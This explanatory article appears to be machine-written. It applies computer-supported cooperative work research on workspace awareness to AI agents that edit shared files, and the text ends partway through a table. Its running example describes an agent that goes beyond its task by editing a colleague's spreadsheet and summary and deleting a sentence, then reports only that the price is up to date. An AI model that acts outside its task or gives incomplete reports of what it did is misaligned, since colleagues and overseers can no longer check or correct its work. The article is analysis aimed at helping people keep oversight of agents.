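# Workspace awareness for AI agents: how teams notice what agents do and change

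## What is workspace awareness?

Workspace awareness is a person's up-to-the-moment understanding of what someone else is doing in a shared workspace, such as a table covered in paper, a whiteboard, a document that several people have open, or a folder of code. Researchers in computer-supported cooperative work, the study of how groups work together through computers, developed the idea in the 1990s. They were building programs that let people in different places edit the same page at the same time, and users kept losing track of one another.

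The difficulty has returned with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents now edit files, designs and records that people are also working on, and those people have to find out what changed and why. Most of the terms for discussing this come from the older research, which began by studying people working side by side.

### Two people at a table

When two people sit at a table and lay out a newspaper page from paper articles, headlines and pictures, neither has to report anything to the other. Each can see the other reach for a photograph and move it, and can hear the scissors. In *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware*, the computer scientists Gutwin and Greenberg (2001) report watching nine pairs do this task and other pairs do puzzles. The participants regularly turned their heads to watch their partners, and many talked as they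 worked, saying things like "I'm going to cut this article". In one puzzle, a participant found a piece that the partner still needed and put it in place for her.

People working close together also keep their hands out of each other's way. Gutwin and Greenberg quote the researcher John Tang, who studied design teams and described "coordinated dances" among their hands. Hardly anyone sets out to do this, because people are trying to finish the page and become aware of their partner as they work.

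### What shared software took away

Software for working together at a distance, which researchers call groupware, removed most of this. Gutwin and Greenberg give two of their three reasons as the limits of the equipment and of the actions themselves. Screens, mice and keyboards carry only a fraction of what eyes and ears pick up at a table, and people's actions on a computer give others less to notice. *A Framework of Awareness for Small Groups in Shared-Workspace Groupware*, an earlier version of the same work, compares picking up an object to take it away with selecting it with a mouse and pressing the delete key. Lifting the object takes a while and anyone nearby can watch, but the key press makes it disappear at once.

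The remaining reason is software design. Users of a shared drawing program see only what its programmer decided to show them about each other. Most programs of the time showed less than they could have, which better hardware would not have fixed.

Gutwin and Greenberg's example is GroupSketchpad, a whiteboard shared between networked computers. Both people work on the same drawing, but each can scroll independently, and here they have scrolled to different parts of the board, so their views only partly overlap. Each sees the other only as a small pointer, and there is no sound. They have to ask each other where they are or what they are drawing. Gutwin and Greenberg suggest that recreating this at a real whiteboard would mean putting blinders on both people, blocking their ears and standing them right up against their own part of the drawing.

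In this example, both people have identical, correct copies of the drawing, but they still cannot point at things, offer help at the right moment or guess what the other will do next. Keeping copies of a file in sync does not keep people informed about each other.

### Why written reports were a poor substitute

One remedy, common in systems of the 1980s, is to have people write down what they are doing. Quilt, a program for collaborative writing, had annotations, email and a record of past activity. RCS, which stores successive versions of files, prompted authors to describe each change. In 1992, Dourish and Bellotti's *Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces* described the problems with relying on such reports.

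The person who writes the report does extra work, and the benefit goes to colleagues. Dourish and Bellotti cite Jonathan Grudin, who listed this mismatch among the reasons that collaborative systems fail. The writer also has to guess what readers will find relevant, and may guess wrong, because relevance depends on what each reader is doing. The writer largely controls when the report is sent, so it may arrive when the reader has no use for it. Because it goes out through a separate channel, it is not beside the paragraph it describes when the reader later has a question about that paragraph.

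They were almost as critical of software that assigned fixed roles. If the software lets reviewers only read and annotate, others can guess roughly what a colleague with that role is doing. But the role shows only the kind of activity, not its content, and it restricts what each person may do, even though people swap roles all the time in natural collaboration.

Their evidence for an alternative came from ShrEdit, a text editor for several simultaneous users, which they studied with Judy and Gary Olson. Groups of three designers who had worked together before sat in separate locations with an audio or video link. After two practice problems, each group had 90 minutes to design an automatic post office that would run day and night without staff. ShrEdit had no roles and required no reports. It showed everyone's typing to the whole group almost immediately, but little else.

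Dourish and Bellotti analysed videotapes of four groups of designers. Without planning to, the designers moved continually between working separately, discussing who should do what, and focusing closely on a single item together. Often one designer stopped typing to watch another's text appear, and sometimes a debate or a reorganisation of the document followed. One group agreed that each member would have a window that everyone could read but only that member would type in, although the software did not enforce this.

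The designers complained afterwards that the editor, ShrEdit, did not display other people's cursors. They thought its built-in commands for finding or following a colleague were clumsy, so they hardly used them and preferred to ask. When one designer asked another what he or she was doing, the other replied, "I'm down in the fax stuff."

Dourish and Bellotti studied only four groups and had no comparison group working with a different editor. The designers could also talk the whole time, and much of their awareness clearly came from talking, so the study cannot show how much the live text contributed on its own. It does show that experienced colleagues could divide and redivide their work without written reports or fixed roles, which the designers of the earlier systems had assumed groups would need.

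Dourish and Bellotti drew a general proposal from this, which they called shared feedback. The software should automatically collect information about each person's activity and present it inside the workspace, together with the object it concerns. People can then look at it when they need to, without anyone having to write it. The idea also applies to work that isn't live. Change bars, the marks in a margin beside altered lines, help a colleague who arrives later, and Dourish and Bellotti thought these marks could also show who made the change and what kind of change it was.

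### The framework

Gutwin and Greenberg later gathered ideas like these into a framework for designers. Their definition ties workspace awareness to another person's interaction with the shared workspace, which excludes two kinds of knowledge. The first is knowledge of the workspace alone, so someone who knows a document by heart but doesn't know who is rewriting it lacks workspace awareness. The second is knowledge of events outside the workspace or the task, such as whether a colleague is in the office and free to talk. That boundary becomes awkward with AI agents, which may send an email or alter a database elsewhere while editing a document.

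The framework then lists what there is to know, sorted by simple questions.

| Question | About the present | About the past |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Is anyone here? Who is it? Whose action is that? | Who has been here, and when? |
| What | What is this person doing, to which object, and for what purpose? | What has this person done so far? |
| Where | Where is this person working and looking? How much can they see, and how much can they change? | Which parts has this person visited? |
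| When | | When did the event take place? |
| How | | How did the operation happen, and how did the object get into its present state? |

Most of this is common sense, as Gutwin and Greenberg say, but the list makes omissions easy to spot. For example, it separates what a person can see from what a person can change, because the area within someone's reach is sometimes larger than the area in view. The list leaves out the future because software can capture what people are doing and have done, but predicting what they will do next takes inference. A program doesn't have to display every item. If each member of a group always works in an assigned area, nobody needs a display of locations. The column about the past overlaps with what researchers call change awareness, which is knowing what others changed while one was away.

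People gather this knowledge in three ways. One is *consequential communication*, the information they pick up from watching or hearing someone work, which the worker did not mean to send. Gutwin and Greenberg borrow an example from Donald Norman: when an airline captain reaches across the cockpit to lower the landing-gear lever, the first officer sees the movement and knows what the captain has done. They also cite a study in which pilots spent over 60 per cent of their time looking across at their partner's display while the partner operated it, apparently to see what the partner was doing as well as what was on the display.

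*Feedthrough* is information that reaches others through visible changes in the objects in a workspace. In the air traffic control centre at Calgary airport, the departures controller cannot monitor everything the arrivals controller does. But when an aircraft's status on the departures screen changes from "approaching" to "landed", the departures controller can infer what the arrivals controller has been doing. Unlike watching someone's body, feedthrough can work even when the person who acted is out of sight or has left.

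*Intentional communication* is what people deliberately convey about their work through speech, gestures or messages. It includes answers to direct questions and remarks made aloud to no one in particular. Controllers in the London Underground, for example, curse or sing bits of songs aloud, and their colleagues still pick up what is going on.

The last part of the framework covers how people use awareness. They need it to judge when to switch between separate and joint work, which Gutwin and Greenberg call the management of coupling. In a study they quote, financial dealers timed remarks to the moment when a colleague finished writing a ticket or swallowed a mouthful of lunch. Awareness also shortens conversation. Someone who knows that their partner can see the right part of the puzzle can ask whether "it" will fit, without describing the arch, the tower and the side of the picture. Awareness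 helps people coordinate, whether to avoid bumping hands or to decide who does which job next. It also helps them anticipate what others will do. The Calgary controllers often moved the cursor over an incoming aircraft before the regional controller had signalled the handover. Finally, awareness lets people help each other, because a helper has to know what the other person is trying to do and how far the work has got.

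Gutwin and Greenberg developed these ideas for a fairly narrow case, in which two to five people work at the same time from different places on a medium-sized flat surface, such as a page layout or a diagram. They make and arrange things, and shift often between individual and shared work. An agent working overnight in a code base of thousands of files is a very different case.

The observations behind the framework were also informal. They consisted of laboratory tasks, about six hours in the production room of a student newspaper, and about four hours with the Calgary controllers. In some of the laboratory tasks, a researcher took part as a partner. Much of the rest of the framework came from earlier literature and from the researchers' own attempts to build displays. The framework is best taken as a careful checklist. It doesn't offer a way to rank the items by importance, and experiments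 are needed to find out whether a particular display helps people.

### Too little information, or too much

Gutwin and Greenberg treat workspace awareness as a special case of situation awareness, a concept that grew out of research on military pilots. They rely on a definition by Mica Endsley, who in 1995 divided situation awareness into three levels:

1. perceiving the relevant elements of the environment
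2. comprehending what they mean for the task
3. predicting their state in the near future

For someone who shares a document, this might mean seeing that a colleague has deleted a table, understanding that the colleague is trying to meet a length limit, and expecting the appendix to be cut next. Each level depends on the ones below it, so a person who misses the deletion can't interpret it.

A pilot in combat lacks needed information because too much arrives to take in, whereas a person sorting slides through groupware lacks it because the software conveys too little of what they could see and hear at a real table. Gutwin and Greenberg therefore concentrated on perception and comprehension, and in practice on getting enough information onto the screen, though they granted that prediction can also fail.

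That emphasis may not carry over to AI agents. An agent can make changes faster than anyone can read them, which puts its human colleagues in a position closer to the pilot's. In that case, showing more information on the screen may not help.

### AI agents and the records they leave

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as file editors, browsers and command lines. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used products. To be included, a system had to work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps, act directly on its environment (in practice, write to a computer as well as read from it), and cope with loose instructions and unfamiliar tasks. The language model produces text, including requests to use a tool. Surrounding software, called a harness, carries out the requests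 and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next step. The person who gave the agent its task is the delegator. Teammates whose work the agent also affects may not know the task exists.

Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses "trajectory" for the full record of a run, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the results. An action log is narrower and covers only what the agent read, ran and changed, in time order. The software that carries out the agent's work makes this log, whereas the reasoning and closing message in a trajectory are the model's own account. Even a complete trajectory can leave the result in doubt. In Anthropic's example, an agent says at the end that it has booked a flight, and the test is whether a reservation exists in the database.

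OpenAI's developer documentation page *Tracing* gives an example of how much activity a record of agents' work can cover. In 1 minute and 37 seconds, a main agent and two subagents, to which it had handed parts of the task, produced 11 model responses and made 10 tool calls. They used 252,468 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. For each tool call, the record can include the tool's name, the arguments, the result, the duration and whether the call succeeded. The software assembles this record after the agent finishes its turn, but a separate stream of events shows progress while the agent works.

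Products differ considerably in how much of an agent's activity they let people see. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 products they studied showed detailed action traces with visible reasoning, while another 6 showed only summarised reasoning, without detailed traces of tool use. For many of the agents sold to businesses, they could not tell from public information whether customers could monitor individual runs.

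Such records avoid the burden that Dourish and Bellotti objected to in 1992, because software collects them and colleagues don't have to stop work to write them. A model can also write a summary at very little cost. But the summary still depends on a guess about what its readers need, and the trace is still kept in a developer's dashboard, away from the document. A teammate who wonders why a paragraph has changed must know that the trace exists, have permission to open it, and find the right step among all the others. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) drew on the workspace awareness framework to make an agent's work visible to its collaborators. In the design program Figma, a small character moves around a shared canvas to mark where the agent is working.

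## What does a team need to know about an agent's work?

Suppose three people are preparing a proposal for a client. Ana manages the account, Ben keeps the spreadsheet of prices, and Carla looks after a one-page summary for the firm's directors. Ana tells an agent to raise the annual price in the proposal from $48,000 to $52,000. The agent types the new figure into the proposal's price table, but the table draws on Ben's spreadsheet and goes back to the old figure when it refreshes, so the agent changes the price in the spreadsheet. It then searches the project folder for the old price, finds it in Carla's summary, replaces it, and deletes a sentence that says the price is the same as last year's. The run takes 40 seconds, and Ana gets a message that the price is up to date.

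Each of these edits is defensible, but Ana asked for only one of them. Ben and Carla asked for none and may not know that an agent was running. The workspace awareness framework's questions of who, what, where, when and how are a reasonable list of what they would want to know, though most are harder to answer when an agent did the work.

### Who made the change?

Among human colleagues, a name is usually enough to answer every "who" question in the framework. With an agent, a teammate may need to know which agent acted, which model and configuration it was running, who delegated the task, and whose account it used.

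Ben needs to know the person, the agent and the account for different reasons. He can ask Ana for an explanation. Knowing that an agent entered the figures helps him decide how carefully to check them. To prevent a repeat, he has to find out which account opened the spreadsheet, because permissions belong to accounts. When the agent works through Ana's account, the spreadsheet's version history shows only her name, so Ben will naturally assume that she typed the number.

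An agent's model and configuration have no close counterpart among human colleagues. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, point out that the "same" agent may behave differently from one session to the next. The provider may update the model, someone may rewrite the agent's standing instructions or give it another tool, and memory stored from earlier sessions may change what it retrieves. Users often can't control these changes and may not hear of them. People change too, but Ben would notice if a stranger took over Ana's job. A team may have learned from twenty runs that its agent leaves spreadsheets alone, but those runs may have used a setup that no longer exists.

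Teams can make authorship visible by marking it in the document. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) describe doing this in their own shared workspace at Microsoft Research. They set up some agents to wrap their own additions in explicit markers, linked to entries in a ledger, so that readers could tell them from text that people had written. This works for new paragraphs but helps Carla less, because a deleted sentence leaves nothing to wrap.

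### What did it do, and what for?

"What" covers the action, its object and the intention behind it. The first two look easy because software can compute a diff, a comparison of two versions that shows what was added, deleted or changed. Carla's diff would show a new number and a missing sentence.

Dourish and Bellotti separated the content of a contribution from its character, meaning its significance for the whole group and its goals. Carla can read the content in the diff, but she may not be able to tell from it whether the firm has decided on a new price or somebody has corrected a typing error. She needs to know which, because she should warn the directors only in the first case.

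Intention could mean the goal Ana had in mind or the goal the agent states. Ana wanted a correct proposal and may not have thought about the summary page. In its message, the agent might give "consistency across documents" as its reason for editing that page. Ana may also know something she never typed, such as that the client accepted the higher price in return for a longer contract, and no record of the agent's run would contain it.

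Lindley and colleagues saw this gap when they interviewed and observed four members of a scientific team between March and June 2026. The members were moving from occasional use of AI to a structured agent workflow. They specialized in different fields and often passed each other code and analyses that an agent had generated. These handoffs frequently conveyed what the work was but not the reasons the next person needed to continue it. Checking was also hard to assign, because a single output could need more than one specialist to verify it. The study had only four participants, so it can show that these problems occur but not how common they are.

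### Where, when and how did it work?

A team needs a list of locations to know where an agent is working. A person at a shared whiteboard is in one place, but the agent in the example worked in three files within a minute, and an agent with subagents can work in several at once.

The list also includes what someone can see and what they can change. An agent's closest equivalent to a field of view is its context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. Suppose a note at the top of Ben's spreadsheet says that prices are frozen until Friday. An action log could show that the agent read the sheet, but Ben still couldn't tell whether the note influenced what the model did next. Lindley and colleagues had a similar problem. Their workspace held so much material, and it was so unclear what was "in" an agent's context, that they found it hard to establish what they and the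 agent were both working from. What an agent can change is easier to find out, since it depends on the account's permissions, which often cover far more than anyone expects the agent to touch.

The "when" question is difficult because agents work quickly. Gutwin and Greenberg advise designers to update a display as often as the information in it changes. A display could keep up with an agent that edits three files in 40 seconds, but few people could follow it, and Ben would have to be watching at the right moment. In practice, the team learns about much of the agent's work after it happens. They then mainly need to know the order of the agent's edits relative to other people's actions, such as whether the summary page changed before or after Carla sent it to the directors.

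Some moments in a run also matter more than others. Lou and colleagues argue that an agent's course of action takes shape during the run, and that early steps can commit it to later ones without anyone noticing. A person following the run therefore has to recognise its turning points as well as notice its outputs. In the example, the turning point was the step from the proposal into Ben's spreadsheet, which took perhaps a second and looked like any other tool call. That step turned a correction to one document into a change to shared data.

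"How" includes the attempts that failed. The agent first typed over the price in the proposal and then found that the table had gone back to the old figure. This failed edit explains why the agent went to the spreadsheet, but comparing the proposal before and after the run doesn't reveal it. An agent can be easier to follow than a person in this respect, because a trajectory can keep every false start and few people write theirs down.

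Here is the whole example, element by element.

| Element | A teammate's question | Record that could answer it | What the reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who: agent | Did a person or an agent change my price? | The spreadsheet's version history | Whether an agent was involved at all, if it used Ana's account |
| Who: model and configuration | Is this the setup we used last month? | The model version, instructions and tools recorded with the run | Whether a different setup behaves differently on this kind of task |
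| Who: delegator | Whom do I ask about this? | The request at the start of the trajectory | Whether Ana meant it to cover other people's files |
| Who: account | Whose permissions opened my spreadsheet? | The spreadsheet's access log | Whether Ben would have agreed |
| What: action | What changed on my page? | A diff of the summary page | Which changes Ana asked for and which the agent added |
| What: object | Which files did it edit? | The action log | Which other documents take their price from the spreadsheet |
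| What: intention | Why did it delete my sentence? | The agent's stated reasoning and closing message | Whether the stated reason led to the deletion |
| Where: location | Did it open anything else? | The action log, including files it only read | Whether what it read affected what it wrote |
| Where: reach | What else could it have changed? | The account's permissions | What it is likely to change next time |
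| When | Did my page change before or after I sent it? | The times of the edit and the email | Which version the directors have read |
| How | Why did a change to the proposal end up in my spreadsheet? | The trajectory, including the failed attempt | Whether the agent could have done the job without touching the spreadsheet |

The records in the third column are in different places, and Ben and Carla may not be allowed to open all of them. They could answer some of their hardest questions from the trajectory, but it is probably in Ana's session. A more detailed log of the agent's activity wouldn't fill several of the gaps in the last column, because they concern what Ana meant, what Ben would have accepted, and what the directors have read.

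### Where the comparison with a colleague fails

The framework grew out of watching people, whose movements show others what they are doing. An agent changes a cell by sending a request to a program, so there is no movement to see. If a cursor moves to the cell, a designer has added it to represent the work, and it may lag behind the edits or show only one of three places the agent is editing.

Feedthrough, the information in changed objects, carries over better. Ben can see that the price is different. But a change is informative only to a reader who knows how such changes normally happen. The Calgary controllers learned something from the word "landed" because they knew how an aircraft gets that status. The new price, by contrast, could have come from Ana, an agent, an import or a formula.

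An agent's stated reason for a change is also weak evidence. Lou and colleagues warn that a model's fluent explanation can be coherent without having much basis. People also give wrong or self-serving reasons, so the difference between agents and people is easy to exaggerate, but Lou and colleagues argue that shared norms and accountability constrain human teammates. If Ana tells Ben why she changed his spreadsheet, she will have to stand by her answer next week. An agent asked the same question generates new text, which may sound plausible whatever produced the edit. Ben can use that explanation as a lead to check against the action log, but not as proof of why the agent made the change.

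Early groupware conveyed too little information, but the second team that Lindley and colleagues studied, a machine-learning research group, had more than its members could absorb. In interviews and a workshop, seven members reported that agents increased the volume of code and analysis, which widened the gap between what the team produced and what any one person understood. The team caught up in weekly, fortnightly and quarterly meetings. Between meetings, members could think they shared an objective but have slightly different ideas of what it was, and often nobody noticed until the next meeting. These are the team's own impressions. The team had adopted agents unevenly, and nobody measured the gap.

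Adding records does little to help someone who doesn't know there is anything to look for. Gutwin and Greenberg base their account on psychologist Ulric Neisser's cycle, in which what people already know directs where they look, and what they find updates what they know. Carla finished her page last week and has no reason to open its version history, so even a complete log of the agent's run would be useless to her until something prompted her to look.

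### Reports are cheap to write but not to read

Agents remove most of the writing work that Dourish and Bellotti objected to in 1992. An agent could write separate accounts for Ana, Ben and Carla. But readers can still end up doing work that mainly benefits someone else. Ana gets a finished proposal, while Ben and Carla get something to read and check. Each further report gives them more work but adds almost none to Ana's.

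Deciding what is relevant to each person also remains difficult. Ben wants to know which cell changed and whether any formula depends on it, and Carla wants to know whether the new price is final. A well-configured agent might have a description of their jobs, but what is relevant to them also changes from day to day. If Carla sent her page to the directors this morning, the deleted sentence matters much more than it did yesterday.

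Delivery remains a problem, and keeping reports and background material where everyone can open them solves only part of it. The scientific team kept slides, notes, data definitions and earlier work in a repository it called Common Context. According to Lindley and colleagues, the repository was useful because agents could draw connections between studies, and it helped members who were rarely in the same place stay aware of the work. But people did not necessarily check it for updates, it did not highlight what had changed, and the agents did not reliably bring up earlier material when it became relevant.

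Lindley and colleagues' own workspace was lopsided in another way. It held 186 meeting transcripts, too many to reread, but not the records of people's sessions with agents, where Ben would find out why an agent had gone into his spreadsheet. They suggest attaching a reason to a change, and keeping only the reasoning without which a decision would later be hard to assess. That sounds right, but a person or program still has to guess in advance which reasoning will be relevant, even if there is less to guess about.

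### Can a team and an agent share an understanding?

Researchers who study teams have extended situation awareness from individuals to groups. In a team with good situation awareness, the members' perceptions, interpretations and predictions are similar enough for them to act together. Researchers usually assume that members maintain this awareness by comparing how they understand the situation, and that repeated comparison makes their understanding more similar.

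Lou and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds for agents that revise their plans, give explanations that are hard to verify, and change between sessions. They argue that repeated updates could widen a divergence instead of correcting it, and that people and an agent could still share a picture of the task after the people have lost any real oversight. The price change is a mild case of the second possibility, because Ana would agree with everything in the agent's closing message but had no say in whether it edited Ben's spreadsheet.

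They propose the term *projection congruence* for how far a person and an AI system anticipate similar futures and weigh competing objectives in the same way. If someone had asked Ana beforehand which files the agent would change, she would probably have named one. Comparing that answer with the action log would be a simple way to test whether people can predict the agents they delegate to, without asking what an agent "understands".

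All of this is conceptual, and Lou and colleagues report no experiment or field data of their own. They list how to measure projection congruence as an open question. They also analyze only one person working with one agent, which leaves out Ben and Carla. The claim that awareness can coexist with lost oversight is plausible but still a hypothesis.

Lindley and colleagues have a stronger basis for their framework, though they say it is also untested. They note that goals, plans and specifications stay in a repository after the work has moved on, so an agent can retrieve last month's goal and act on it without any sign that the team has dropped it. People therefore need to know a document's standing as well as its contents, for example whether it is current or superseded, and whether colleagues accept or oppose it. They suggest that systems ask for human attention at "consequential moments",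 when someone is about to act on a document of uncertain standing and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread. Writing a new price into a spreadsheet that feeds other documents seems to qualify.

Their evidence consists of the two team studies and their own experience, and they used AI to help analyse the interviews. Some of the earlier research they cite involved tests. In 2024, Shaikh and colleagues had language models generate turns in existing dialogues and found fewer of the moves people use to check that they have understood each other. In 2026, Gloaguen and colleagues found that files of background context made agents more expensive to run and did not generally improve their success. These results bear on whether agents pick up what a team knows, but they don't show whether the team knows what the agents did.

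Team members can also disagree with each other without noticing. The scientific team used "question loops", in which an agent asked the group structured questions one at a time before starting work. One question drew three different answers from three members, revealing a disagreement that no record of an agent's activity would have shown.

### Awareness as a skill

The mapping so far treats awareness as a set of facts that a team either has or lacks. Kjeld Schmidt, who studies cooperative work, objected to this view in a 2002 article, *The Problem with 'Awareness'*, reprinted in *Cooperative Work and Coordinative Practices* (Schmidt, 2011). Researchers had used the word for both lunchtime chat over a video link and typed messages that interrupt people, and it no longer had one clear meaning. Schmidt wanted them to specify what people are supposed to be aware *of*, and to stop treating awareness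 as a separate thing people have in their minds, since it is closer to carefulness, which is a way of doing something else.

Schmidt describes awareness as two skills that depend on each other, rather than as information people passively receive. People *monitor* colleagues' work to see whether it is going as expected, and they *display* the parts of their own work that colleagues are likely to care about. In a London Underground control room, an operator on the phone to a distant colleague raised his voice and repeated certain details so that the people beside him would hear them too. People also adjust how noticeable they are. During a handover, someone may stare openly at a colleague's work to show they are ready to take over, while at other times they will listen without showing it. Schmidt calls this "appropriate obtrusiveness", and it requires knowing the job and the other people.

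By that standard an ordinary action log is a poor display, because it shows the same thing whatever Ben is worried about. Software could do better by selecting what to show according to the reader, the purpose and the risk, as Lindley and colleagues recommend, but they haven't tested whether an agent can do that well enough to be useful. Monitoring the agent is also a problem. Ben may have learned over several years which of Ana's changes need a second look, but he has no such history with the agent, and a model update can make whatever he has learned about it out of date.

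Records are still useful despite this criticism. Schmidt says that people display their work partly by leaving traces in the workplace, and a marker beside an edited paragraph is one such trace. People also can't monitor work skilfully if the record doesn't exist or they can't open it. The list of elements is a good way to find these omissions, but filling in every element would not guarantee that Carla notices the missing sentence.

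Schmidt (2016), in *Treacherous Ground*, went further and criticised himself for continuing to write about "awareness practices" as though awareness were a distinct activity after he had argued that it was not. He now advised researchers to study particular kinds of work and the cues that skilled workers attend to. An observer who sees two programmers looking at a screen learns little without knowing which parts of the code they consider important. For the proposal, this means finding out how someone who maintains price lists interprets a changed price, which a general-purpose activity display won't reveal. The field has not settled the argument. In the same journal issue, Schmidt and Randall (2016), in *Preface to the Special Issue on 'Reconsidering "Awareness" in CSCW'*, wrote that researchers were nowhere near a consensus on what awareness is.

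Josh Tenenberg, Wolff-Michael Roth and David Socha studied the two programmers. One had replaced a colleague halfway through a task, and he and his partner had to work out what the task was and what remained to be done. The researchers concluded that cooperation depends on each person taking account of what the other has taken into account. Schmidt accepted this for the two programmers but denied that it was true of cooperative work in general. His counterexample was a steel rolling mill, where people coordinated fast, time-critical work without being able to see or speak to each other. They could do this because they were competent and the work was well organised.

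Organising the work can also reduce how much a team has to notice about an agent. If the firm had used permissions to enforce a rule that no agent may change the price spreadsheet without Ben's approval, the agent would have had to stop after its first attempt failed. Ben would have heard about the new price before it spread, without having to watch the agent.

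## How do people notice an agent working in the same document?

Permissions work best when a team can divide a job in advance. They help less when a person and an agent are editing the same page at once, because each can accidentally undo the other's work. Groupware designers addressed this problem between people with presence indicators, which show who is active in a workspace and where. The most familiar is probably a colleague's coloured cursor in an online document. Research prototypes now show agents' activity in similar displays, though one of the clearest experiments on whether such displays help involved only people.

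### Displays built for people

The simplest display is the *telepointer*, a copy of one person's mouse pointer on everyone else's screen. If Ana circles a heading, Ben sees her pointer circle it, as long as he has that heading on his screen too. A *multi-user scrollbar* helps when he doesn't. It draws a bar for each colleague next to the reader's own scrollbar, and the bar's position and length show which part of the document that colleague has in view. Ben can see that Ana is near the end, but not what she is doing there.

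An overview shows the whole workspace in a small window in the corner of the screen. Designers can add everyone's pointers, objects as they move, and a rectangle around the area each person has in view. Researchers call the result a *radar view*.

Gutwin and Greenberg (1998), in *The Effects of Workspace Awareness Support*, tested whether these additions were useful. They built a program for assembling pipelines on a work area four times the width and height of the screen. Forty people from the student community at the University of Calgary worked in pairs, at separate computers. Partners could talk freely but couldn't see each other's screens. Ten pairs started with the radar view and the other ten with a plain overview, which left out the pointers and the partner's rectangle and showed an object's new position only after someone had put it down.

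Each pair did three tasks. In *Follow*, one partner had a map of ten joints, and the other had to find each joint and weld it. In *Copy*, both partners built the same structure from separate stockpiles, but only one had a picture of it. In *Direct*, one partner, who had a map but could see the work only in the miniature, talked the other through adding six pieces of pipe.

| Task | Average time, radar view | Average time, plain overview | Words spent on directions or naming pieces, radar view | The same, plain overview |
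|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 3.2 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 99 | 221 |
| Copy | 3.4 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 129 | 73 |
| Direct | 3.2 minutes | 4.4 minutes | 224 | 281 |

The differences in time for Follow and Direct were statistically significant, as was the difference in words for Follow. The videotapes suggest a reason for the differences in Follow, where pairs with the radar view mostly stopped describing places because the welder could scroll until the two rectangles lined up. Pairs with the plain overview had to explain, sometimes more than once, that a weld was "near the bottom in the middle section".

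In the Direct task, the radar view let the person with the map see a wrong turn as it began and correct it at once. The plain overview showed the mistake only after the partner had put a piece down. Partners often put a piece down to show where they were, then picked it up and moved on, so with the overview, the person with the map could also end up giving directions from a place the partner had already left.

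The copy task showed no benefit. Dropping a piece indicated which one to use about as well as dragging it did, and many of the pairs using the radar view described the pieces in words anyway. One participant said she kept forgetting that she and her partner could both see the same radar view.

The two groups did not differ in how they rated the effort after these tasks. But after trying both displays, all 38 people who answered preferred the radar view overall. Pairs who moved from the radar view to the plain overview also became slower on average at the Follow and Direct tasks, even though they had already practised them.

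This is good evidence for a narrow claim, because the tasks depended on locations that were hard to put into words. Gutwin and Greenberg expected the benefit to be harder to measure in ordinary work, where only some tasks are like that. The radar view also added rectangles, pointers and continuous movement all at once, so the experiment can't show which helped most. Continuous movement matters a great deal for agents, because an agent can easily present all its work only as a finished result, as the plain overview did.

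### Watching an agent work

Son and colleagues built their first Figma agent to avoid that. The designer speaks a request and can click on an object while saying something like "make this larger". A language model then chooses from 38 Figma operations, such as creating a rectangle. The changes appear on the canvas as the software makes them, and the agent's character floats nearby with a short progress message. Another model call compares the canvas before and after and checks whether the plan is complete. If not, the cycle repeats, up to ten times.

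Ten professional designers used this agent for about 40 minutes each, first to make one section of a web page and then a whole page. In interviews afterwards, all ten said they could anticipate the agent's next steps. Five had noticed it misinterpreting the task, and four had realised from watching it that their own instructions were unclear. One designer contrasted it with agents that produce long explanations: "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening." Another saw where the agent was taking the top section of the page and began looking for reference images for the next section.

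Most of the designers also wanted to join in, either by borrowing a half-finished element for their own design or by editing something directly to show the agent what they meant. But the prototype tracked changes to the canvas without separating the designer's from the agent's, and the agent sometimes misread or reversed edits that a designer made during a run. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening and saved their ideas for the interview. Six designers also said they were reluctant because of other agents they had used, which they feared would lose track of the job if someone changed things halfway.

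These findings come from designers' own accounts. The study didn't test whether designers could predict what the agent would do next. It also had no comparison group with the character or the progress messages switched off, so it can't show which part of the display made the agent easy to follow. The evidence on why designers stopped intervening is stronger, because they were describing something that happened to them during the session.

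### Awareness has to run both ways

In the first prototype, the designer could follow the agent, but the agent could not recognise the designer's work. Son and colleagues added this ability in a second agent, Cleo, which works out who changed what in two ways.

When a run starts, a model compares the current canvas with the canvas as Cleo left it. Cleo was idle in between, so the designer must have made any changes. During the run, a model compares the canvas with what Cleo's operations should have produced. If Cleo drew a blue button and it is now green, the designer must have recoloured it.

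Another model call then determines whether the edit should affect Cleo's plan. Its instructions are to leave the plan alone unless the edit conflicts with the overall direction. Cleo's other instructions are not to delete or reverse the designer's changes without an explicit request, to skip any part of the job the designer has already finished, and to leave alone any copies the designer makes of Cleo's work.

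Cleo receives detailed information only about the top layer of objects, so a change deep inside a group is harder to detect. This method also attributes every edit the agent didn't make to "the user", so it couldn't tell Ana's edits from Ben's if both were on the canvas.

Cleo's progress messages are under ten words long and mostly report what Cleo has just done, but they can also mention a significant edit by the designer. A designer who has just moved a heading, for example, can then see that the agent has registered the move. Without some sign of this, the designer has to keep watching or say aloud what the edit was supposed to convey.

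### What designers did while Cleo worked

Twelve designers, with an average of 4.2 years' experience, used Cleo for a 30-minute task with set requirements and a 40-minute task in which they designed a web page for a start-up. A day later, they watched clips of their own sessions and explained what they had been doing. Son and colleagues divided the sessions into 255 turns, each a complete run by Cleo in response to one request.

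Designers watched Cleo in 70.20 per cent of the 255 turns, and in 69.41 per cent they left it alone for at least part of the turn to do something else. They worked on the canvas at the same time as Cleo in 33.73 per cent (86 turns), gave it new spoken instructions in 26.67 per cent, and stopped it in 7.06 per cent. These figures overlap because a designer could do several of these things in one turn.

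Designers worked concurrently with Cleo in five ways. Sometimes they edited the same element together with Cleo, or completed a part of the job that Cleo hadn't reached. They also made changes to show what they wanted, copied partial results for use elsewhere, or duplicated an unfinished design and developed the copy while Cleo continued with the original.

Every intervention followed a period of watching. The researchers identified six triggers, and counted how many turns contained each of them.

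| What prompted the designer | Share of turns | What the designer then did |
|---|---|---|
| Cleo's unfinished work suggested a new idea | 4.31% | Worked alongside Cleo |
| The designer wanted to see or use a result sooner | 14.51% | Worked alongside Cleo |
| The work was ready for fine detail | 9.80% | Worked alongside Cleo |
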